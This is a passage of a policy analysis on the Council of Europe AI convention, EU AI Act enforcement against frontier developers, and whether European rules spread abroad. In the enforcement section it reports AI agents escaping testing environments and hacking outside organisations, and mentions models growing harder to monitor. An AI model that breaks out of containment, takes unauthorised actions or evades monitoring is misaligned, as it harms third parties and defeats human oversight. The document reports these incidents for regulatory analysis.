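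The new Congress that meets in January 2027 hardly changes this, even though Democrats will control both houses. The House has no vote on treaties, and the Senate can't take up a treaty that the president has not sent. Even if the president sent it, approval would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate. No party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so supporters would need a good number of Republicans. The earliest realistic opening is a new president in January 2029.

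Even a president willing to join would probably want to attach conditions. The United States joined the Budapest Convention with reservations and declarations, but the AI convention allows only one reservation, a federal clause much like the one the United States used then. Even with that reservation, the treaty must bind the central government. Article 3 makes up for much of the missing flexibility. The United States could declare that it will take "other appropriate measures" on companies, and the Senate could record its own understanding of what that phrase means.

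A president might also try to join without a Senate vote. The Obama administration joined the Minamata Convention on mercury this way in 2013, arguing that existing American law already met its terms. The AI convention is loose enough for a similar argument, though senators would probably object. But a president who relied on existing law could not use the treaty to give companies new duties, and a successor could withdraw with three months' notice.

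Whichever way the United States joined, the convention would mainly affect federal agencies and their contractors. If OpenAI or Anthropic ran a system for a welfare agency, the government would have to apply the convention to that work. For the companies' commercial products, the government could choose its own measures, including voluntary ones. The domestic basis for the public-sector rules has also shrunk, because the Trump administration rescinded the Biden executive order that had guided the American negotiators.

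In 2026 the Council of Europe also signed a framework cooperation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights in the age of AI (Council of Europe, 2026), but this does not make the company subject to the convention.

### Britain's position

The United Kingdom signed the convention on the first day but had not ratified it by late October 2026. Ratification is much easier there than in the United States. Under a 2010 act, the government lays a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and can then ratify it unless either house objects. The House of Commons can keep blocking ratification through repeated votes, but this is unlikely when the government has a majority there.

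A treaty doesn't change British law by itself, so ministers normally get domestic law ready before they ratify. They might need to do very little for the AI convention, because existing law and voluntary measures can both count towards compliance. British ratification would help bring the treaty into force, but it would give Google DeepMind in London new duties only if the government chose wording like Norway's and then made rules to match. Britain supported the American position on companies during the talks, which suggests it would choose weaker wording, though it has filed no declaration.

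### Was the compromise worth it?

Critics argue that the drafters weakened the treaty to keep the United States in, and that most of the danger comes from the companies it regulates lightly. Civil society groups warned during the negotiations that leaving companies out would make the treaty merely symbolic. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, regretted that the text does not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

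Companies' behaviour supports the critics. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part as observers, but industry attendance at the plenary meetings fell considerably after a consolidated draft came out in July 2023. Hoxtell reports that American companies expected no new regulation from the treaty, while European ones would have to follow the AI Act anyway.

EU negotiators knowingly accepted a looser text. The AI Act would bind companies in Europe regardless of the treaty, so a loose text would have little effect within the EU and might attract more countries. Many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, thought broad participation mattered more than an ambitious text. Uruguay's signature is some evidence for this view. It's also hard to blame the United States alone, because Britain, Canada and Japan wanted the same freedom and might also have stayed out of a stricter treaty.

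Defenders can add that members may tighten a broad treaty later, by amendment or protocol. The drafters called it a "framework" that further instruments could supplement, and the conference can propose additions. But an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so each new member gains a veto over stricter wording. A protocol would avoid the veto but bind only the states that ratified it. Protocols can also be slow to take effect, and after four years the Budapest Convention's second protocol still lacked the ratifications it needed.

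The EU accepted the looser text but has so far not gotten American ratification in return. A protocol on testing frontier models would have the most effect if it included the states where developers build them. Among the current signatories, those are the United States, the United Kingdom and, through the EU, France.

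## What does the EU AI Act require of frontier developers based elsewhere?

The AI Act binds a developer in San Francisco that sells its models in the EU, whether or not the United States ratifies the Council of Europe's convention. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products, took effect on August 2, 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

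### How the Act reaches a company with no European office

Under Article 2, the Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is established, trained the model, or keeps its servers. The Act calls such a company a provider. A provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of business, whether for money or for free.

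A Californian developer with no staff in Europe places its model on the EU market if it sells a bank in Madrid access over the internet or lets the bank download the model for free. The rules for general-purpose models would normally not apply if the developer sold the model only in the United States and turned European customers away.

Article 2 also covers AI systems whose output is used in the EU. The Act can therefore cover software that a recruiter in Ohio uses to rank applicants for a job in Lyon, even though nobody sold the software in Europe. But this provision applies to finished systems, not the models they are built on, so the main test for a frontier developer is still whether it has put a model on the European market.

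Article 54 also requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing a model there. The representative checks that the provider has done its paperwork, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why.

The representative gives the Commission an address but doesn't make a fine much easier to collect. The Commission can enforce a fine against a company's assets in the EU, but American courts generally don't enforce foreign penalties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in Dublin, so the difficulty of collecting a fine is mostly theoretical in their case. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin, quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, argues that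 a US address "does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach".

The Act's copyright provisions have the widest geographic reach. EU law lets authors and publishers opt out of having their work copied for data mining, and a provider must have a policy for respecting those opt-outs. Recital 106 of the Act extends this to training anywhere in the world. If a Texas developer trains a model on articles from a French newspaper that has opted out and then sells it in the EU, under the recital it should have followed the EU rule. The stated aim is to keep companies from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under looser copyright law.

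It is uncertain how far a court would apply EU copyright rules to copying done outside the EU. A recital explains a law but is not binding by itself, and copyright law normally applies only within its own territory. Article 53 is binding, and it requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, so the AI Office could fault a developer's policy even if the copying was legal in Texas.

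### What every provider must do

Article 53 gives all providers of general-purpose models four duties:

- Write technical documentation on the model, including how the company trained and tested it, and give it to the AI Office on request.
- Give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
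- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

A company that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. None of the four duties requires the Commission's approval before release. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, however, Bertuzzi expects some of the most advanced models to reach Europe a few weeks late while companies finish their compliance work.

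Many developers have published only sketchy summaries of their training content or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("The EU asks AI developers to detail their safety practices").

### The extra duties for the most capable models

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Every leading model is probably well above that threshold. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and that a provider above it can argue that its model's characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk.

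A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power long before they use it, so they usually know this before training ends.

Providers of these models then have four more duties under Article 55:

- Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
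- Assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model, and the buildings and machines it runs on, against theft and attack.

The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Act demands more of a frontier developer than the Council of Europe's convention does, and it is the only one of the two that a developer can violate.

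The Act leaves each provider to judge first what level of risk requires it to stop, and the AI Office can challenge that judgement later.

Models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The delay matters little to frontier developers, who replace their best models within months.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests are enough or when to call in outside evaluators. The Commission therefore had independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

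A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. Before it releases a model in the EU, it must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and how it has dealt with them. It must also normally let independent evaluators test the model. The chapter sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

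Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply, while other companies must show it some other way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information.

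Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. It complained in 2025 that the rest of the Code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. According to Bertuzzi, Meta was still the notable exception among leading Western developers when enforcement began in August 2026.

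Meta refused to sign the Code, but it still has all of its duties under the Act. It avoids only the Code's specific promises, such as the five-day deadline.

### What the 2026 amendment left alone

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act for the first time, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for hiring, credit decisions and policing, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, the new date is August 2, 2028. The rules for general-purpose models, including the duties on systemic risk, stayed on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

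The amendment mostly adds supervision for frontier developers. When a company builds an AI system on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office now generally supervises the system as well as the model. As supervisor, it can carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

### Enforcement, step by step

The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and turns to its escalating formal powers when these aren't enough, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

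| Step | What the Commission can do | Reported use by December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Require documents and answers | Yes, from August 24 |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it | None |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk | None |
| Market restriction (Article 93) | Require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
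| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission can evaluate a model if the company's answers are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, issues an alert about it. A regulation of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), lets evaluators request the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the company gives its own staff. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would show it what the evaluators are doing. Few frontier developers have given outside testers that much access.

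If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. The company can instead offer commitments, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases similarly.

In urgent cases, the Commission can provisionally block a model from the market before it opens proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. This is probably the fastest way for the EU to affect a dangerous model, but customers outside Europe, such as those in Texas, could go on using it.

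Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can also ask to see the file. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

Article 101 also lets the Commission fine a company for ignoring an information request, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover for these offences, but Article 101 sets the same ceiling for every offence it lists.

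Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, so the most the Commission could fine it in 2026 is 3% of that, or about $12 billion. The €15 million figure is the ceiling only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The maximum fine is based on revenue in the previous financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. A developer with revenue of €10 billion last year and €40 billion this year would face a fine of at most €300 million, less than 1% of its current revenue. The company would probably fear losing the European market much more than the fine.

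### The wait for Mythos

Without these powers, the Commission had to ask Anthropic to let it examine the Mythos model. Anthropic announced Mythos, which was unusually good at hacking, in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. On May 11 a Commission spokesman told reporters that OpenAI had offered access to its newest model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no such offer, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. At the end of the month officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask in person, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

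Anthropic agreed in June, about two months after announcing the model. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, it offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that companies would have to comply with such requests from August. That may not hold in a case like Mythos. If Anthropic had not given anyone in the EU access to the model, it could have argued that the model was not on the European market and that the Commission therefore had no right to evaluate it.

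### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for providers. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55.

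Two days later Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but did not name them. The Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some. It asked companies how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

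The Commission also wrote about copyright to more than 30 AI companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and risks a fine if it doesn't answer that.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, a Commission official told Reuters in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about a German website, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Companies therefore seem to be reporting incidents to the AI Office, although outsiders cannot know how many go unreported.

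On October 9, Virkkunen told a special meeting of the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered, among other things, whether the companies' models run in environments the models can't break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On October 14, at a summit in Dublin, she announced that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules".

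Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about AI incidents. The AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient, according to a summary of the report in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked for information on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

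The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

This pace is normal for the Commission. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest ones in August 2023. The Commission opened its first proceedings under that law in December 2023, against X, and fined X €120 million two years later. A similar timetable would put the first AI Act fine near the end of 2028, by which time OpenAI and Anthropic will have replaced the models involved many times. The Commission also has to weigh how the US government would react.

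Outside groups want the Commission to go faster. In an open letter described by Uuk, three European organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked it to use every enforcement step available, up to fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

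Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the letter, has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just for supervising general-purpose models. The Commission can also draw on the Scientific Panel and specialised AI safety firms. Forty people can read documents and ask good questions, but running their own tests on every new frontier model would be harder.

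### Does the Act apply before a model's release?

The investigations may depend on whether the Act covers what happened. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. According to Euronews, the agents escaped during tests, before the models were on sale in the EU.

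Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He also finds it a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. The Act's text supports this view, because putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to hack anyone.

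A Commission official, speaking anonymously, gave Euronews a different reading. The Commission won't enforce the Act while a model is being tested, but it believes the Act becomes enforceable if the model escapes and affects the EU market. It compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. One of the hacked organisations had customers in the EU, but the Act applies when a company makes a model available on the market, and hacking a company that does business in Europe is not obviously the same thing.

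The Commission has better arguments elsewhere in the Act:

- Article 55 tells providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release and use.
- Recital 114 expects providers to test models before release and to manage risks "along the entire model's lifecycle".
- Recital 115 expects a report if the development or use of a model causes a serious incident.
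- The duty to notify the Commission can begin before training ends.

These provisions would make little sense if nothing before release counted. One way to reconcile them with the exemption is to read the Act as exempting research while it is under way, but making a company answer for that work once it releases the model. If OpenAI sells a model in Europe, the AI Office could then ask how it assessed the model's risks during development, and fault it if the tests were careless. Bloomberg's sources seem to have something like this in mind, since they suggested the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

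That argument works only if the model reaches the European market, so it would not apply to a developer that abandons a model after an incident. However, the exemption covers only work done before release and would not protect further tests on a model already on sale in the EU.

*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning temporary testing outside a laboratory. An agent that reaches the internet is outside the laboratory, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, so the term fits a planned trial much better than an accident.

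Companies also use unreleased models internally, for example to write code. Under recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer whose unreleased model only runs research experiments could probably rely on this. The argument is weaker if the model writes code for the company's commercial products, because that work may well be essential to them. If the model breaks into another organisation's systems and exposes personal data, the developer could hardly claim that nobody's rights were affected.

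No court has ruled on any of this, and a company would very likely challenge a fine. Scannell's broader point, that the law's drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests, seems right. The Commission is in a strong position when a developer sells the model in Europe but a fairly weak one when the developer keeps it in-house, partly because there are then no European sales to restrict.

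## Do companies apply European rules outside Europe?

The AI Act covers the models a developer sells in Europe and leaves the developer free to treat customers elsewhere differently. Some companies prefer to treat all customers alike. In the spring of 2018, just before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies to comply with it. Frankenreiter recounts in *Cost-Based California Effects* that they applied the new terms to users everywhere, although American law required much less of them.

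If developers treated AI safety rules the same way, a rule made in Brussels would change how companies test models in California without the US Senate having to ratify anything.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can spread its standards without the help of international institutions or other governments. A company that has to meet a strict rule in one large market may find it cheaper to meet the rule everywhere than to run two versions of its business. Bradford later set out five conditions for this:

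- Market size: the market has to be so large that companies would rather follow its rules than leave. The EU has nearly 450 million people.
- Regulatory capacity: the government needs officials who can write workable rules and punish companies that ignore them.
- Strict rules: if American law already demanded as much, companies would gain nothing by copying the European standard.
- Targets that cannot move away: an investor can shift money to Singapore to escape a European tax, but a company that wants customers in Madrid has to follow the rules that protect people in Madrid.
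- Products that are costly to split by market: two American companies with large sales in Europe may need the EU's approval to merge, and they can't merge only in America.

In an interview with the Revue Européenne du Droit, Bradford said the EU was the only jurisdiction that met all of these conditions. Bradford sees building strong regulators as a government's choice, not an automatic result of having a large market.

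Frontier AI fits the theory fairly well in some respects. Europe is a large market, the AI Act is stricter than American federal law, and European customers can't move. But a developer can hold a model back from Europe, and the cost of offering a separate European version depends on what the rule requires. Crum adds that the AI Act mostly sets procedures and leaves much of their content open, which gives companies a less complete standard to apply elsewhere.

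### One company, three rules

Suppose a Californian developer earns $400 million a year in profit in the EU and $1.6 billion elsewhere. All the figures in this example are invented. When the EU introduces a new rule, the company can follow it worldwide, make a separate European version, or withdraw from Europe.

Whether a company applies European rules outside Europe depends on three costs. The first is the cost of complying at all. The second is what the company would lose in other markets by following the rules there too, for example because a cautious product sells less well. The third is the cost of maintaining a separate European version, which would avoid that loss.

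| Rule (millions of dollars a year, invented) | Cost of meeting it | Loss in other markets | Cost of two versions | Profit with one worldwide practice | Profit with a European version | Profit after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to an AI | 1 | 20 | 2 | 1,979 | **1,997** | 1,600 |
| Test models for severe risks before release | 60 | 30 | 150 | **1,910** | 1,790 | 1,600 |
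| Do not train on most of the current data | 100 | 350 | 450 | 1,550 | 1,450 | **1,600** |

The company would show the notice only to visitors in Europe, because a website can easily check their location. It would test its models for everyone, because a separate model for Europe would cost far more than the small loss from testing elsewhere. It would leave Europe rather than give up most of its training data.

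Market size limits how much the company will pay to stay in Europe. If its European profit were only $80 million, it would withdraw rather than pay a total of $90 million to comply with the testing rule. A stricter rule therefore doesn't always spread further, because past some point companies leave instead of complying.

The company could also break the rule and hope that nobody notices. This is less attractive when regulators have the capacity to make a penalty likely and costly.

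### Which duties are hard to keep inside Europe?

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, extended Bradford's theory to AI. They pointed out that some rules require "early forking", meaning a company must change something fundamental early in development and then maintain two lines of technology. A rule about training requires early forking because the developer trains a model once, at great expense, and then sells copies of it everywhere. A rule about what appears on the screen applies much later, when changes are cheap.

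Once a developer has tested a model for dangerous abilities, the results apply to every copy of that model, wherever the customer lives. But the developer can still choose to act on those results only in Europe.

| Duty | Could a developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to an AI | Easily, by showing the notice only to European users |
| Send regulators a report on the model | Yes, because no other government has to receive it |
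| Add a filter that refuses dangerous requests | Often, because the filter can run separately from the model |
| Test the model for severe risks | With difficulty, if it sells the same model everywhere |
| Protect the model from theft | No, because a copy stolen in Texas is as useful to the thief as one stolen in Paris |

A developer can also limit a testing duty by releasing the model in the United States first and finishing the European tests later. The tests help American users only if the company releases the model everywhere at about the same time, or fixes the problems it finds for everyone.

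The AI Act also requires companies to reduce systemic risks in the EU. Limiting this duty to the EU makes little practical difference for the worst risks, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon in Ohio can endanger people in Lyon. For a risk such as voter manipulation, a company could more plausibly protect only Europeans.

### What American websites promised after the GDPR

Privacy law has given researchers their best chance so far to test the theory. Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites about once a week from November 2017 to October 2019. The GDPR took effect during that period, on May 25, 2018. The sample included 357 websites that were popular in the United States and run from outside the EU. The other 336 served Germany or the United Kingdom, which was then an EU member.

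Many American sites changed their policies in the weeks around that date, which seems at first to support Bradford. To see who benefited, Frankenreiter compared the April and October 2018 policies of 150 randomly sampled American sites. Each policy was scored on nine GDPR requirements, such as a right to have personal data deleted, with separate scores for what the site promised American users and what it promised Europeans.

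By October 2018, only 10 of the 150 sites (6.7%) met more than half of the requirements for American users, while 52 (34.7%) did so for Europeans. Sites scored an average of 1.23 out of nine for Americans and 2.98 for Europeans. Most of the sites that strengthened their policies had taken steps to keep the new rights from Americans.

Some companies limited European data protections by region, in different ways. Amazon rewrote the policies on its European websites but not on its American one. WhatsApp did the same, even though its owner, Facebook, was the standard example of a company that applied European rules worldwide. Pinterest showed everyone the same text but reserved certain rights for users in Europe. Airbnb's policy at first let anyone ask for their data to be erased, but in January 2019 the company limited this to "certain jurisdictions".

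Frankenreiter also found that larger websites were more likely to extend the new rights to Americans, as were dating and adult websites. The share of European visitors made no clear difference. If companies had mainly wanted to avoid the cost of running two systems, the rights should have been extended more often by small websites, which can least afford two systems, and by websites with many European visitors. Frankenreiter concludes that companies probably wanted to reassure customers who care about privacy, and that the largest may have hoped to persuade American politicians that no new law was needed.

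Such motives could apply to OpenAI or Google, which are large and under close political scrutiny. But a company that follows a rule everywhere to protect its reputation can stop when public or political attitudes change, as Airbnb did. Stopping would be much harder if the company could not offer different versions of its product in different regions.

Written policies are also limited as evidence because they show only what companies promise, and the rights in them are among the easiest things to restrict to one group of users. Facebook announced that facial recognition would be off unless users turned it on, but then left it on by default for many Americans while Europeans had to opt in.

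### What the websites did

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, measured the behavior of more than 110,000 websites, rather than their promises, from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. They counted how many other companies' servers each site contacted when someone opened it. Advertisers and analytics firms use these contacts to track people.

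On websites in the EU with European audiences, the number fell by 7.6% immediately after the GDPR took effect. On websites outside the EU with non-EU audiences, where the law does not apply, it fell by 2.2%. The researchers treat this second drop as a Brussels effect, since no law required it. A scandal over Facebook's handling of data had broken two months earlier, but they found that it could not fully explain the change.

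The effect was short-lived. In a VoxEU article about an earlier version of the study, the researchers estimated that websites with audiences outside the EU returned to their old level after about four months, and that European websites were on course to do so after 22 months. They suggest that websites were cautious while the law's reach was unclear, and grew more comfortable as regulators published guidance and lawyers worked out what the law allowed.

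AI developers may behave similarly. Nobody yet knows how the AI Office will interpret many of the AI Act's duties, and until a developer finds out, it might do more worldwide than it needs to. Any such caution in 2026 would be weak evidence of how developers will behave in 2028.

Most of the drop that Peukert and colleagues found came from less popular websites, whereas Frankenreiter found that larger websites were more generous. The two results may reflect different pressures on small and large websites. A small website without a lawyer might well remove a tracker for everyone, while a large one has the resources to sort visitors by country and extends rights to Americans only when it sees a benefit.

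*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) gives less support to the theory. It estimates that the GDPR reduced the number of trackers on an affected publisher's website by three to four. When the researchers compared only Europeans on European sites with Americans on sites outside the EU, they got a similar result, so they concluded that any spillover beyond Europe was limited.

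The difference between Europe and elsewhere is still large. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, visited the same popular websites from servers in ten countries. They found that the sites made 50.5% fewer connections to trackers when the visitor appeared to be in Germany or Spain than in the eight countries outside the EU. Of the 420 sites that worked in every country:

- 119 showed a cookie banner in all ten countries
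- 97 showed no banner anywhere
- 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain

Yu and colleagues call the 119 sites, or 28%, a "moderate Brussels effect", but they think EU law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield" that protects people in Europe and few others. Even "moderate" may slightly overstate the effect, because most of the ten countries require some kind of notice under their own laws.

Splitting has also become easier. In 990 of the 4,200 visits, the website contacted an address that OneTrust, a company that sells cookie banners, uses to look up a visitor's location. Websites can now buy a system for treating Europeans differently instead of building their own. Bradford's fifth condition can therefore weaken after a law is passed, as other businesses make splitting cheaper.

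### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022

In an August 2022 report, Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that companies would probably apply parts of the AI Act outside Europe, with different odds for each type of rule. The Act was then still a proposal and had no rules for general-purpose models, which they called foundation models, but they noted that lawmakers might add some.

| Type of rule | Prediction in 2022 | Position in early December 2026 |
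|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Likely for some, such as medical devices and software for managing workers; less likely for credit scoring and government uses | Not yet tested, because the EU has delayed these rules until December 2027 or later |
| Banned uses | Unlikely, with a small chance that the ban on manipulation would change how social media recommends content | The bans apply, but there is no clear case of a company changing its products elsewhere because of them |
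| Telling people when they are dealing with AI | A modest chance, because notices are cheap and customers might value them | The rules began to apply in August 2026, so it is too early to tell |
| General-purpose models | Possible, particularly if developers had to change the models themselves | The EU added duties in the final Act; developers test their models for all markets, but many did so already |

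Their most confident prediction was that companies would extend the duties for high-risk systems outside Europe, particularly those on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity, which mostly concern how a company works internally. Nobody can check this before the rules apply, and the delay gives companies at least another year to build separate systems for Europe.

Their reasoning about general-purpose models was sound but concerned a different kind of rule. They imagined that a developer might build its model so that a European company could legally use it in a hiring tool or a medical device. The EU instead placed duties directly on the developer. In one respect, this makes a worldwide effect more likely, because the developer can't leave compliance entirely to its customers.

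### Companies that cite the AI Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation studied 2,973 companies worldwide and found that 47% of those that cite the EU AI Act in their public disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation called this evidence of a Brussels effect (reported in Hajdari, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Euronews).

The percentage describes a small group of companies. Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those, about 205 companies, mentioned the Act. About 96 of the 205 were from outside the EU, or some 3% of the whole sample. About 34 of those 96 (35%) were American.

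A company can also mention the AI Act without applying it to customers outside Europe. For example, an American insurer might say in its annual report that the Act could raise its costs. Another company might write that it is following developments in Brussels, or that its European branch complies.

Hajdari says the companies outside the EU have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but many of the American ones do substantial business in the EU, so some of them were probably describing rules that already applied to them or soon would.

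Other results from the study suggest that companies have changed their paperwork more than their practice. The companies that cited the Act often had a clear AI strategy and board oversight, and those outside the EU did better on this than European ones. But only 12.4% of all companies had a policy that requires a person to review individual AI decisions. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four checked whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

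*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, is hopeful about the foundation's results but accepts that mentions in company policies are not the real test. The author thinks it matters more whether people can find out when a company uses AI on them and challenge the result. The author also notes that some American technology firms responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services.

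The study covers companies in every sector, and very few of them build frontier models. It is therefore better evidence about the banks and software firms that use AI than about OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Models that reached Europe late

In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the AI policy research organisation GovAI examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

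GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases and used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each. It tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation, above all to data protection law, which made companies cautious about training on personal data. It attributes nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Models that handle images, sound or video were affected more than text-only models.

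Britain has kept data protection rules much like the EU's, which suggests that the text of the law explains only part of the gap between the two. GovAI thinks the EU enforced its rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models.

These cases resemble the third row of the invented example. A restriction on training data is hard to limit to one market, because the company would have to train a separate model. Some companies responded by keeping a model out of Europe for a while and releasing it elsewhere. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU. GovAI's data can't show how often companies quietly changed their training data for all markets, because those models would have been released on time.

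The delays rarely kept Europe from the top model on Epoch AI's index. The UK never had to wait for it. The EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus led the index but was not available there through the company's web app. European software developers could already build products on it.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of the delays. But its data end in May 2026, ten months after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began and before the Commission could enforce them. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

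Simultaneous releases help Americans benefit from European rules. If a developer releases the same model in Europe and the United States on the same day, it has to finish the tests required for Europe before Americans get the model. Bertuzzi expects that some advanced models will now reach Europe a few weeks late, which would weaken this link because the developer could do some of the work after its American release.

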